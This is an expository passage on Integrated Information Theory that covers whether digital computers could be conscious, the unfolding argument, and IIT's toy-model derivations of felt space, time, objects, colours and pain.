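Findlay and colleagues studied pairs of systems made of simple on–off units. One was a small logic circuit, and the other was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory. The computer simulated the circuit and was fully functionally equivalent to it. They then applied IIT's procedure to the computer's physical units, not to the simulated circuit.

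The circuit was integrated, but the computer broke up into many small complexes with trivially small cause–effect structures. According to Tononi and Boly, these structures stayed largely the same whatever the computer was simulating, and the conclusion holds for computers of any size. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without having their experience.

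Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had expected something like this in *Consciousness* (2014), where they suspected that a computer would break into "mini-complexes" because each component of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. They also pointed out that a simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. This comparison will not persuade a functionalist, who identifies mental states with what they do, because a simulated calculator really does calculate. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like a star's gravity or more like calculation.

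Chalmers raised a more technical problem, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses. IIT requires searching every grain for the one with the most integrated information, so a researcher might be able to recover the circuit's structure by grouping the computer's parts into large "macro units" that interact just as the circuit's units do. Tononi and Boly have rules that would block this: a macro unit has to be integrated in its own right, and a small unit can belong to only one macro unit or pass on the influence of only one. In an ordinary computer, the same processor updates every part of the simulation in turn, so it would have to serve many macro units at once, which the second rule forbids.

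These rules depend on the principle of maximal existence as well as the axioms. Someone who accepted that experiences are cause–effect structures, but allowed units to share a processor, might reach a different conclusion about computers. The example may also need updating, because Findlay and colleagues' work predates the 2025 revision to intrinsic information, under which a perfectly predictable system has a φ of zero. If the logic gates never make errors, both the circuit and the computer have a φ of zero under the revised measure, and neither is conscious. Adding a little noise to the gates would presumably restore the difference between them.

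The result applies to how conventional computers work, not to silicon as such. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Marshall, Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about machines than Tononi and Boly. They hold that the functions a computer performs do not make it conscious, but that researchers still have to study whether some computers could be conscious because of their physical cause–effect power.

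### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog turned this separation of behaviour from experience into an objection. They start from the mathematical result that a *recurrent* network, in which signals can return to where they started, has a *feedforward* equivalent, in which signals travel only one way.

In the two-unit example, an engineer could replace two updates of A and B with six units in three layers: A₀ and B₀, then A₁ and B₁, then A₂ and B₂. A₁ copies B₀ with probability 0.9, B₁ copies A₀ with probability 0.8, and the last layer copies the middle one in the same way. Starting from 10, the probability that A₂ is ON is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, the same as for A after two steps in the original pair. But no unit in the layered version can affect itself, even indirectly, so φ is zero throughout. Each further step needs two more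 units, so a thousand steps would take 2,002 units.

Suppose someone unfolds a human brain in this way. The unfolded network would press the same buttons and give the same reports as the person in every experiment of a given length. According to IIT, the person is conscious and the network is not. If the network's reports count as evidence of experience, IIT is false. If they don't, no experiment could show that IIT is right about the difference, and the theory is untestable.

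Tononi and Boly reply that the argument assumes functionalism. Systems that behave identically must be equally conscious only if behaviour defines consciousness, and Tononi and Boly define consciousness by what it is like from within. They find it ironic that Oizumi and colleagues had already used the same mathematical result in 2014 to support the opposite conclusion.

This reply isn't enough, because the objection assumes only that researchers test theories using what subjects say and do, and doesn't depend on a definition of consciousness. A better answer is that IIT's proponents plan to test the theory on people before extending it to other systems. It could fail those tests, for example if damage to the supposed main complex left experience unchanged. In that sense IIT is testable, even though nobody can directly test its claim about the unfolded network.

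The answer still concedes to Doerig and colleagues that human reports support IIT only if they come from experience, and that IIT itself implies identical reports could come from a system without any. Each of us can rule this out in our own case and reasonably assume the same of people with similar brains. For computers and unfolded networks, IIT's conclusion is an inference that no behaviour could show to be wrong. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) accepts this kind of situation and argues that the dispute with functionalism will depend on which theory better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become.

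Functionalists have a similar problem. A lookup table listing the right output for every possible input could in principle match a person's behaviour. Functionalists who don't want to call the table conscious have to consider what happens inside a system, and behaviour can't settle that either. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that theories based on function, like those based on causal structure, can fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. The unfolding argument is therefore a weaker reason to prefer functionalism than it first appears.

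### Intelligence without experience

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. One of their main arguments is that intelligence and consciousness are different things.

In *Unconscious by default*, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Any ability that cognitive science could measure in a machine then counts as intelligence, even one closely tied to consciousness in humans, such as monitoring one's own mental states. He concludes that their definition rules out conscious AI before anyone has done an experiment. He also suspects that the idea of a consciousness separate from all function may be abandoned, as *élan vital* was, the special force that people once thought living things must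 contain.

Fleming is right that a definition can't settle the matter. IIT doesn't need one, because it has an independent test, examining the hardware for a large complex. But a silicon machine with enough feedback among its physical parts could pass that test, so it doesn't justify a general conclusion about silicon. Seth, Block and Tononi need other grounds for their conclusion, such as the theories they discuss according to which consciousness depends on its substrate.

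## Why does space feel extended?

Haun and Tononi's *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019) was the first full attempt to derive an accidental property of experience from a cause–effect structure. The property was extendedness, the way a wall, the sky or one's own body feels spread out. People can pick out parts of experienced space by introspection, so researchers can compare it with a structure in some detail. Philosophers usually illustrate the hard problem with colours and pains, but a colour such as blue seems to have no parts that people can pick out this way.

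### Spots on a wall

The person in the bedroom can attend to a patch of white wall the size of a plate, one the size of a coin, or the whole wall. Haun and Tononi call any such patch a *spot*. A spot need not look different from its surroundings. They reason that a fly landing on the wall has to land somewhere, so a spot of the right size was already there.

Suppose the person attends to a plate-sized spot, and then to another one half a plate further to the right. Four relations hold among these spots and others:

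- *Reflexivity*: each spot overlaps itself.
- *Inclusion*: the first plate contains a coin-sized spot at its centre, and itself lies inside a larger spot, the left half of the wall.
- *Connection*: the two plates partly overlap, and the area they share is also a spot.
- *Fusion*: the two plates together make a wider patch, which is also a spot.

The only exceptions are the whole visual field, which no larger spot contains, and the smallest points, which contain no smaller ones. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia and colleagues (2021) hold that the relations are true of every conceivable spatial experience. IIT sets a similar standard for its axioms, which must be true of every conceivable experience.

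Haun and Tononi build the other properties of space from these relations. To see how, we can label eight neighbouring pieces along the wall A to H, so that CDE is the spot covering C, D and E.

| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region | All the spots that a spot includes | CDE includes CD and DE |
| Location | All the spots that include it | CDE lies inside BCDE, CDEF and the whole row |
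| Size | The number of spots in its region | CDE is larger than CD |
| Boundary | The smallest spots that partly overlap it | For ABCD, only DE |
| Distance | The smallest spot that two spots can both grow into | For BC and FG, BCDEFG |

A spot's location is defined by the larger regions that contain it, much as a postal address places a house in a street, a town and a country. The region ABCD has no boundary on its left because there is no spot beyond the leftmost one, A. This fits the way the visual field seems to stop without a visible edge.

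### A row of eight units

Haun and Tononi then simulated a row of eight on–off units, also labelled A to H. Each unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and of strength ¼ to each immediate neighbour. At each update, a unit will be ON with probability s⁵ / (s⁵ + ¼), where s is the total strength of its connections from units that are currently ON. A unit that is ON therefore stays ON with probability 0.80 if both neighbours are OFF and 0.97 if both are ON. A unit that is OFF turns ON with probability 0.11 if both neighbours are ON, and never does if both are OFF.

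In the main simulation, all eight units are OFF. With D OFF, C stays OFF with probability 0.998, but this falls to 0.970 if noise replaces D's influence. C has the same small effect on D, so the pair CD has an irreducible effect, "C OFF, D OFF", with a φ of 0.081. Its cause covers the same two units, with a φ of 0.052, so the distinction's φ is 0.052.

Barrett and colleagues explain that, in general, a continuous stretch of units can't be divided without cutting a connection, whereas a set with a gap can be divided at the gap. In the simulation, however, a set with a one-unit gap can still form a mechanism. C and E do because both influence D, but C and F don't because they have no neighbour in common. Of the 255 possible subsets, 133 specify distinctions, which is the number of subsets with no gap wider than one unit.

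For most of these distinctions, the cause and the effect cover the same units. CDE and DEF therefore overlap on D and E. Their overlap, DE, is also a distinction, which gives connection, and so is their union, CDEF, which gives fusion. CDE also includes DE. Its cause overlaps its effect, which gives reflexivity. Haun and Tononi call a structure organized in this way an *extension*. They found that 81 of the 133 distinctions were extended in both directions, toward larger and smaller distinctions. Another 36 were extended in one direction, and 16 covered only a single unit and were not extended. The whole structure had 7,976 relations between pairs of distinctions and more than 870,000 among triples.

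An experience needs distinctions of intermediate size to feel extended. If only the single units specified distinctions, there would be no larger spots. If only the whole row specified one, the experience would be at most an undifferentiated lump. If the single units and the whole row did, but nothing in between, every unit would belong to the row but none would be next to any other. In the two-unit example, each distinction overlaps itself but not the other, so the pair has reflexivity without connection, fusion or inclusion, and its experience would not feel spatial.

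For comparison, Haun and Tononi rewired the eight units roughly at random, keeping the number of connections the same. The new network had more distinctions (153), but none was extended, and 18 did not even overlap themselves. The rewiring also made some connections negative, so that one unit could help turn another OFF. This changed two things at once, and a better control would have kept every connection positive. Haun and Tononi also chose settings for the row that made its structure "especially clear and easy to describe", though they report that other settings gave similar results.

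A wall has two dimensions, so they also built a honeycomb grid in which each unit has six neighbours. They examined only a sample of distinctions in one corner, and these were related in the same ways as those in the row. But both structures have one dimension more than expected under one mathematical definition, which involves covering a space with small overlapping pieces. On a line, no point has to lie in more than two pieces, and on a surface, no point has to lie in more than three. By this measure, the row's structure has two dimensions and the honeycomb's has three. Distinctions such as BD, which skip a unit, give the row some thickness, like a ribbon. Since IIT requires the structure to account for every feature of an experience, either flat visual space has a slight thickness or the cortex must be wired differently from the model.

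### Why a map is not enough

The visual cortex contains maps of the retina, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points of light. These maps appear to explain visual space, but Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) argue in *Of maps and grids* that a map by itself explains only what a system can do.

In a simulation, two systems turned an eye toward a bright dot. Each had seven light receptors, seven middle units and four muscle units. Every receptor was connected to one middle unit, so both systems had an orderly map of the retina. The grid system also had weak connections between neighbouring middle units, which the map system lacked. Both typically centred the dot within 50 time steps, and their input–output behaviour was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

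The grid and the map had completely different causal structures. The grid's seven middle units formed a single complex with 79 distinctions, while the map's split into seven separate units, each with one distinction about itself. An outside observer can see that C sits between B and D on the map, but C's position makes no difference to the system. If someone shuffled the units and kept each one's wiring to its receptor and muscles, every cause and effect would stay the same.

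Coordinates have the same limitation. Tononi and Boly point out that a pair of numbers such as (3, 5) indicates a place only if there is already a space for it. A computer can store two such pairs and calculate the distance between them when needed. The person looking at the wall seems to have all the places and distances in view at once, without calculating anything. The spatial layout of the outside world doesn't explain why space feels extended either, because a dream of the night sky also feels extended.

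A functionalist could reply that the whole wall seems present only because any part of it becomes available as soon as the person attends to it. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that the existence of unattended spots is an inference. Introspection can't easily settle the matter, because a person can pick out a spot only by attending to it.

Grasso and colleagues predict from their comparison that if a surgeon scrambled the connections from the receptors to the grid, and rewired the muscles to compensate, the eye would follow a moving dot as well as before, but the dot would seem to jump around at random. This implication of IIT would be hard to test, because if the surgeon also rewired the connections that control speech, the person would report that the dot moved smoothly.

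Haun and Tononi estimate that areas with orderly maps make up more than a third of the human cortex. Many of these areas, including the primary visual cortex, also have strong connections between nearby neurons, which makes them grids. The relay neurons in the thalamus, which pass signals from the eyes to the cortex, form maps without such connections. When people lose the visual cortex on one side, that half of space is often missing rather than dark, and they may not notice. This fits the theory, but the damage destroys both the map and the grid, so it can't show which matters.

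### What would an inactive grid experience?

In IIT, a silent neuron still contributes to the cause–effect structure as long as it could fire. A silent but functional visual cortex should therefore support an experience of pure, empty extent, and researchers have begun to explore this prediction with experienced meditators. Strengthening the connections between neighbouring neurons should also change how space feels, even if the neurons fire exactly as before. A perceptual training experiment is based on this idea.

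The 2025 revision of intrinsic information, which requires some unpredictability, creates a problem for Haun and Tononi's original example, a row of units. A unit in the row cannot turn ON if all its inputs are OFF, so once the whole row is OFF, it is certain to stay OFF. Its φ is therefore zero under the revised measure, which means it is not a complex and has no experience. Real neurons sometimes fire spontaneously, and a little noise of this kind would give the row a small φ. But the experience of empty space would then depend on noise that the 2019 model left out.

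To see what happens when something appears in the space, Haun and Tononi turned C, D, E and F ON. The same mechanisms specified distinctions, but the number of distinctions extended in at least one direction fell from 117 to 75. Relations inside the bright patch generally became stronger, while those placing it within the larger space became weaker. Haun and Tononi interpret this as the patch standing out from a background that remains spatial. That seems right for the patch, but a person who hangs a picture on the wall doesn't obviously find the space any less extended. They would need to explain why such a large change in the structure makes so little difference to how space feels.

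### Does the description of space depend on the theory?

The derivation is most impressive if the four relations come from introspection alone and the grid then turns out to have them. There is some reason to doubt that they come from introspection alone, because Tononi had already proposed in 2014 that grids account for the feeling of space, and because all four relations are kinds of overlap, which IIT's mathematics is designed to find.

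Someone who had never heard of IIT would probably start a description of space with left and right, above and below, and near and far. Tononi did so himself in 2014, in a passage Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The row of units can't account for the difference between left and right, because the inactive row has exactly the same structure if A swaps places with H, B with G and so on. The structure determines which spots lie between which others, but not which end is the left. Haun and Tononi suggest that links to grids for the body might give visual space a centre, and such links might also supply direction. Haun and Tononi leave the experience of depth for later work.

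However, these relations were not invented to suit the grid. Topology and mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes, use very similar ones. Tononi and Boly say that the basic ideas of both disciplines came from spatial experience. This makes the choice of relations less arbitrary, but any structure with parts and wholes might then count as spatial.

A grid has distances because many of its subsets, such as the pair A and H, do not specify distinctions. If all 255 subsets of the eight units specified distinctions over themselves, the smallest distinction containing A and B would cover two units, and so would the smallest one containing A and H. Every unit would then be equally close to every other, and the units would not form a row.

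It is harder to explain why other things ordered in the same way don't feel spatial. On a piano, the middle octave lies inside the full range of notes and partly overlaps the octave that starts halfway up it. The auditory cortex also contains maps in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar pitches. If these maps are grids, IIT implies that even silence should feel extended from low notes to high ones. IIT's proponents could reply that the auditory cortex is wired differently, which anatomists could check, or that silence does feel extended and people overlook it.

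The definition of size could provide a more precise test. The visual cortex devotes much more of its surface to the centre of gaze than to the edges. If more units mean more spots, a book should look much larger when viewed directly than from the corner of the eye. Haun and Tononi expect the geometry of felt space to vary across the visual field because the pattern of connections varies, but they don't calculate by how much.

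Even with these gaps, the account explains more than rival theories. Barrett and colleagues call it a notable achievement and say that no other major theory of consciousness has an account of why space feels extended.

### Aaronson's objection

If eight units can support a tiny extension, a huge sheet of simple units might support an enormous one. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that consequences of this kind refute IIT. His main example was a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, much as DVD players do to correct errors. Every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs, so there is no good place to divide the system. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. However, Aaronson used an older definition of Φ than the one in IIT 3.0, the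 latest version at the time. He concluded that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but could not be sufficient.

In a 14-page reply to Aaronson, Tononi accepted the consequence and went further. He held that even a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which computes whether its inputs differ, would be conscious if it were large enough. In his view, a theory of consciousness should be judged by evidence, not by intuitions about which systems are conscious. He also argued that seeing a blank wall involves a vast number of places and distances, and that something physical has to specify them all. Haun and Tononi's later work supports this reply by showing how a grid could specify these places and distances and by pointing out that the visual cortex is grid-like. If a sheet of neurons supports the felt extent of a wall, it is less absurd that a sheet of other units might do the same.

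Aaronson answered that we need some clear cases to fix what a word means. On his view, a theory that makes a grid of logic gates conscious is no longer about consciousness, just as a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice is broken. It is reasonable to ask for clear cases, but the clearest cases of consciousness are one's own, such as the difference between being awake and being in dreamless sleep. The belief that a grid feels nothing is natural, but it goes beyond these cases.

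Aaronson also accused Tononi of using intuition selectively. Tononi counts it as a success that IIT finds little integration in the cerebellum, which has some 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. But the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness, and if we can use common sense to rule that out, we can use it to rule out a conscious grid too. In a later post, Aaronson stressed that he was asking whether a theory's consequences may be checked against intuition at all. Tononi can avoid the inconsistency by claiming only that the cerebellum contributes little to the patient's own experience, since removing it hardly affects that experience. We have no comparable evidence about an isolated grid, so IIT's conclusion about it is an extrapolation.

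In his last argument, Aaronson noted that someone looking at a rope also sees an ordered series of points. But a long row of logic gates has a tiny Φ by the older definition he used, because a single cut divides the row however long it is. He asked why IIT should attribute experience to a grid of gates, which corresponds to the wall, but not to a row, which corresponds to the rope. IIT's proponents have a good answer, which is that a person sees a rope with the same sheet of cortex they use to see a wall. Short rows can also qualify as conscious under IIT, as the seven-unit grid did.

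Aaronson still rejects the theory, and the subtitle of his 2019 talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* refers to "the Failure of Integrated Information Theory". The theory has since been revised. XOR gates that never make errors are perfectly predictable, so both Tononi's grid and Aaronson's matrix system have a φ of zero under the 2025 measure, but slightly noisy gates would bring the objection back. A large uniform grid might also fail to form a single complex, since many overlapping patches could tie for the highest φ. If it did form one, its Φ could be far larger than Aaronson supposed. He estimated that the Φ of a square grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, but Φ is now a sum over all distinctions and relations, whose number can grow much faster.

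It is still unclear what such a number would mean. *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, in Scientific American, asks what it could be for a grid to have ten times a person's "amount" of consciousness, since it would not have ten times as many experiences or hear sounds ten times as loud. Haun and Tononi's account suggests that the grid would experience an immense, finely detailed, empty expanse, with no objects, thoughts or sense of self. This is easier to accept than a grid with a rich mental life, but IIT would still count the grid as more conscious than any human being.

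## Can time, objects and colours be derived in the same way?

IIT's proponents hope to explain every other accidental property the way Haun and Tononi explained extended space. They describe the components of a content, then look for a circuit whose cause–effect structure matches the description. They have made much more progress with some contents than with others:

| Content | Components | Proposed circuit | What exists so far |
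|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Moments | A row of units with stronger connections in one direction | A simulation of seven units |
| Objects | Configurations of features, and concepts | A branching hierarchy built on grids | An outline |
| Colours and sounds | Unknown | Small, densely connected groups of units | A plan |

### Moments in an extended present

When someone hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the three notes before it still seem present, though they are already slipping away. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) calls this short stretch of felt time the *extended present*. Most estimates of its length range from about 300 milliseconds to three seconds, though William James thought it could last twelve seconds. The shortest interval people can distinguish is probably between 10 and 60 milliseconds.

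The components of the extended present are *moments*. A moment can be as short as one note or pause, or as long as the whole present. The notes draw attention to particular moments but do not create them, since time also seems to flow in silence.

Moments resemble the spots that make up experienced space, except that they have a direction. A spot on a wall stays where it is, while a moment seems to recede from the *now* toward the *then*, the far edge of the present. Comolatti and colleagues call this *directedness*. It also affects how moments relate to one another, as the four notes show:

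- *Directed inclusion*: the whole phrase includes notes 2–4, which share its latest edge, and notes 1–3, which share its earliest edge.
- *Directed connection*: notes 1–3 and notes 2–4 overlap on notes 2–3, which are also a moment. One of the overlapping moments comes before the other.
- *Directed fusion*: notes 1–3 and notes 2–4 together make up the whole phrase and nothing else.

Other properties follow from these. A moment's duration is the number of instants it includes, and the interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects them. Comolatti and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of time is harder to observe than that of space, because attention can't hold a moment still.

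### A grid with a direction

Comolatti and colleagues simulated a row of seven on–off units in the state abcDefG, with only D and G ON. The G end corresponds to the now and the a end to the then. Each unit has a connection of strength 0.3 to itself, 0.6 to its neighbour on the then side and 0.1 to its neighbour on the now side.

As long as the sensory input agrees with a unit's state, the unit keeps that state with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total strength of the inputs in their present states minus the total strength of those that are not. For a unit in the middle of the row, s is 1 when all its inputs are in their present states, so the probability is 0.73. The probability would fall to 0.45 if only the neighbour on the now side were in the opposite state, and to 0.69 if only the neighbour on the then side were. Each unit therefore depends mostly on the neighbour nearer the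 now, and mostly affects the one nearer the then.

Of the 127 possible subsets of units, 79 specified distinctions. Most distinctions in the row that Haun and Tononi used for space had their cause and effect over the same units, but here the two are offset. For example, the mechanism cDef has its cause over Def and its effect over cDe.

The offset also orders the distinctions. The mechanism bcDe has its cause over cDe and its effect over bcD. With the same offset, the effect of cDef covers cDe, the same units as the cause of bcDe, whereas the effect of bcDe shares only D with the cause of cDef. This asymmetry makes cDef the later of the two moments. The units that the two mechanisms share, cDe, also specify a distinction, which gives directed connection. The units they cover together, bcDef, specify another, which includes both moments and gives directed fusion.

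The calculation matches the description of the four notes quite closely, but it covers only part of the structure. Comolatti and colleagues examined relations between pairs of distinctions, and concentrated on mechanisms made of neighbouring units, which account for nearly a third of the 79. If the explanatory identity is right, the other distinctions must also contribute something to how time feels, but it isn't clear what. Comolatti and colleagues also assumed that the grid belongs to a larger complex, which they did not model.

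It is also unclear whether the brain has such grids. Comolatti and colleagues published their account in *iScience* in 2025, and Tononi and Boly say there is still no clear evidence about which circuits support the feeling of flow. They expect to find directed grids in areas that process speech and music, and perhaps motion. The simulation shows that a directed grid could have the right kind of structure, but human experience of time might depend on something else.

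### How can 30 milliseconds hold a second?

In IIT, an experience corresponds to the state of a complex at one time. Comolatti and colleagues assume that each state lasts about 30 milliseconds, yet the experience seems to contain much more time.

They explain this with a *delay line*, a second row of seven units outside the complex. Each sound enters the delay line at the now end and moves one place toward the then end every 30 milliseconds. The delay line sets the state of the grid, so a sound's position in the grid shows how long ago it occurred. In the state abcDefG, the grid holds two tones at once, with silence between them. The tone at G is occurring now, and the tone at D began three steps earlier, about 90 milliseconds ago.

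Seven units can hold 7 × 30 = 210 milliseconds in this way. Tononi and Boly suggest that a larger grid could hold a second or more. At the same rate, one second would need about 34 units and three seconds 100. These figures are plausible for a brain, but nobody has unfolded a grid of that size.

A delay line can keep sounds in order, but according to IIT that isn't enough to make time feel as if it flows. Some brainstem neurons detect microsecond differences between a sound's arrival at the two ears, but nobody experiences those differences as time passing. According to the theory, the feeling must come from the connections within the grid. So if a surgeon reversed the delay line and left the grid alone, the newest note would enter at the grid's "then" end and seem to be the oldest.

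The model also allows for experiences that don't match clock time exactly. A later sound can change how an earlier one seems to have been, which could happen if signals from higher areas altered units near the "then" end. People who know a melody may also feel the next note coming. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that grids in higher auditory areas extend beyond the "now", and that imagining the next note activates units there.

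### Is a static order enough for passage?

Comolatti and colleagues describe felt time as a "static" structure, not a process that unfolds by the clock, so on their account nothing moves within a single experience. A critic can object that a static order is not passage. Encyclopedia volumes on a shelf have an order, and even a direction, but they don't flow. The grid might explain why one note seems to come before another without explaining why the earlier one seems to be slipping away.

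Comolatti and colleagues answer part of this well by arguing that a feeling of passage doesn't require anything to pass. If a person can feel time flow within one experience, whatever explains that feeling has to exist during that experience.

It is less clear that directedness amounts to the feeling of moments slipping away. In the structure, directedness means only that a distinction's cause and effect lie over different units, with the effect nearer one end. The description of moments as "fleeing" comes from introspection. Someone could accept the whole calculation and still think it explains the order of felt time but not its passage.

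The calculation also doesn't determine which way time should seem to flow. The grid has a cause end and an effect end, and Comolatti and colleagues match the cause end to the now. The opposite match might seem more natural, since causes normally come before their effects. They suggest that the now end has many more connections to the areas that control action, which would make the now stand out and could determine the direction of flow. But the seven-unit model doesn't include those connections.

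Another version of the objection concerns how one experience passes into the next. Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan (2025) argue in *In search of lost time* that IIT treats continuity and flow as illusions, even though its proponents claim to start from experience. Sanfey (2024) similarly objects in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* that the theory is built on spatial structures and not on events in time. Neither critique addresses directed grids, which partly answer both. With these grids, flow is a real feature of each experience, and neighbouring experiences share most of their contents, so a tone at G in one state will be at f in the next.

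However, the change from one experience to the next is not part of either experience. If a person feels that their consciousness is a continuous stream, then under IIT that feeling must be part of a single snapshot, and the stream itself is a series of separate snapshots. So Singhal and colleagues still have a point, because IIT explains why experience seems continuous but implies that it is not.

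Some philosophers avoid this problem by holding that an experience itself stretches over time, so that half a second of felt time takes half a second. Comolatti and colleagues reply that it is unclear how parts of an experience that exist at different times could physically overlap. This objection depends on IIT's definition of relations as overlaps over the same units in the same state. A philosopher who doesn't accept that definition could relate the parts in some other way.

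### This A and an A

Adults who can read find it hard to see the letter A as just two sloping strokes and a crossbar, though it must have looked like marks before they learned to read. Tononi and Boly use this change to draw attention to a part of experience that people normally overlook. A reader sees these particular strokes, sees them as forming *this* A, and sees it as *an* A. Similarly, someone who looks at a friend sees this face, at a certain angle and in a certain light, and also sees that it is a face.

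IIT's proponents call the particular arrangement a *configuration*, which is a conjunction of features, such as the letter's left stroke *and* right stroke *and* crossbar. They call the general category a *concept*, which is a disjunction of possible instances, such as a printed capital *or* a small "a" *or* a handwritten one. An object binds a configuration to a concept. It is also part of a larger hierarchy, because an A could not feel like a letter to someone with no other letters to contrast it with.

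The proposed substrate has the same shape. Units at the bottom respond to features at particular places, those above them to conjunctions of features, and those higher up to any of several conjunctions. Tononi and Boly describe these circuits as *rooted trees*, branching downward from a concept, embedded in "pyramids of grids". The grids tie the object to a region of space. The substrate for visual objects is probably in the ventral visual stream, which leads from the early visual areas to areas with cells that respond to faces.

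Tononi and Boly also point out that no complex can have a concept for every category of its own states. For example, three on–off units have eight joint states, which can be grouped into 256 sets, but there are only seven subsets of units to specify those sets.

Nobody has yet published the full account of objects. Albantakis and colleagues mentioned it as ongoing work in 2022, and Hendren and colleagues marked it "in development" in their wiki's contents list in June 2024. In August 2026, Grasso and colleagues still listed the paper, *Why do objects feel the way they do?* by Grasso and Tononi, as in preparation, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

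Disjunction is hard to express in IIT's terms, so the details will matter. Suppose a unit turns ON only if three feature units are all ON. When it is ON, it has only one possible cause, which it specifies with 1 × log₂(1 / 0.125) = 3 ibits under the 2023 formula. Suppose another unit turns ON if *at least one* of three instances of the letter is present. When it is ON, seven of the eight earlier states could have caused it. At most, it can specify that one particular instance was present, with 0.57 × log₂(1 / 0.875) = 0.11 ibits, and all three instances tie at this value.

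A distinction has a single cause state, so this unit can't specify "printed or handwritten". Even if the tie were resolved in favour of the A on the page, the distinction would lack the alternatives that are supposed to make it feel like *an* A. Those would have to come from other distinctions and relations. Tononi and Boly say the units need "special input/output properties", but they haven't yet shown how such units would solve the problem.

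A critic could also question whether concepts are part of experience at all, and say that learning to read changes which lines stand out and what a person is ready to do, such as say "A", but not how the letter looks. Tononi and Boly cite people with agnosia who can copy a drawing accurately without understanding what it shows. This suggests that something is missing from their experience, and the damage is usually in higher visual areas, where IIT would put the concepts. But we would expect the same symptoms on any theory in which those areas recognize objects.

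### Why introspection can't take a colour apart

The redness of a red patch doesn't seem to have parts. The patch has a left half and a right half, but those are parts of the space it fills. Judging that red is closer to orange than to blue compares red with other colours and doesn't reveal anything inside it. The pitch and timbre of a sound don't seem to have parts either. IIT's proponents call these qualities *narrow qualia*.

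If every quality is a structure, red must be one too, and IIT's proponents need to explain why nobody notices the structure. Their explanation depends on attention. The brain has connections that can increase the activity of neighbouring neurons in a grid, so a person can attend to one spot on a wall. There may be no connections that can pick out a few neurons within the small circuit responsible for a colour, so the person would experience the whole structure without being able to single out any part of it. This hypothesis is reasonable and would also explain why colours seem so much more mysterious than space.

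IIT's proponents therefore plan to reverse the method, starting from the circuit and working toward the experience:

1. Researchers would model a *clique*, a small group of densely connected units. For colour, Tononi and Boly suggest certain minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons, in the early visual cortex. Copies of the clique would be found at every position in the grid for visual space.
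2. They would unfold the part of the cause–effect structure that the clique specifies, which IIT calls a *kernel*. Each activity state of the clique would give the kernel for a particular hue.
3. They would compare the kernels with what people can report about colours. The similarities among kernels should match those among hues, and kernels for colours should differ greatly from kernels for sounds. The kernels should also explain how hue is related to brightness and saturation.
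4. They would alter some of the neurons or connections in the clique and find out whether the colour changes as predicted.

Tononi and Boly suggest that researchers who can't measure the connections in enough detail could train an artificial network on natural images, filtered as the eye's light receptors would filter them, and then unfold the circuits that develop.

So far this is only a plan. Tononi and Boly say that IIT researchers have not yet tried to account for narrow qualia. Grasso and colleagues call the approach a "proof of concept", but that description is generous because nobody has yet applied the method to a colour. They acknowledge that unfolding the necessary systems is still computationally prohibitive.

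### A structure or a place in colour space?

Colour scientists usually represent hues as points in a space, with similar hues close together. Some researchers try to characterize a colour experience entirely by its similarities to other experiences. Grasso and colleagues discuss one such project, the Qualia Structure paradigm, which uses people's similarity judgements to build a "periodic table" of qualities.

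IIT's proponents think a hue's quality must come from its own structure, not from its place among the hues a person can experience, because red feels the way it does here and now, while the other colours are absent. Suppose a disease left someone able to see only red. If a hue were only its place among other hues, red would lose its quality, because there would be nothing left to compare it with. In IIT, the person would still see red as long as the relevant cliques specified the same kernel. The similarities between hues would follow from their structures.

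This seems right about what people experience, since red doesn't look like a comparison with other colours. But researchers would still need comparisons to test the plan, because nobody can check a kernel directly against the inner structure of red. They would have to check whether the similarities and differences among several kernels match those among the hues.

That would be a weak test with only a few hues. For three unrelated kernels, there is a one in three chance that the kernels for red and orange will be the most similar pair. Ten hues would give 45 pairs, and it would be very hard to get the order of all 45 right by luck. But IIT still lacks a measure of similarity between structures, and researchers would need to fix one before seeing the kernels. Otherwise they could probably find one that fitted, because even a small clique can have an enormous number of relations.

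### Pain as a compound

Most contents of experience probably combine several kinds of structure. Tononi and Boly give a rough analysis of a burning pain in a fingertip:

| Feature of the pain | Proposed sub-structure |
|---|---|
| Its burning quality | A kernel from a clique in an area for bodily sensation |
| Its place at the fingertip | Part of the extension specified by the same area |
| Its persistence | A flow specified by a directed grid |
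| Its happening to *me* | A high-level concept of oneself |
| Its badness | A conceptual hierarchy that leads up to the concept "bad" |
| The urge to pull away | A high-level concept of an action |

Relations would bind all of these together. None of them has been worked out for pain, and Tononi and Boly say it would be premature to try.

There is some evidence that pain is a compound whose parts, such as a burning sensation and its badness, can be separated. People with a condition called pain asymbolia can tell painful stimuli from other sensations, but the pain doesn't seem to bother them. The condition doesn't show what kind of structure each part has.

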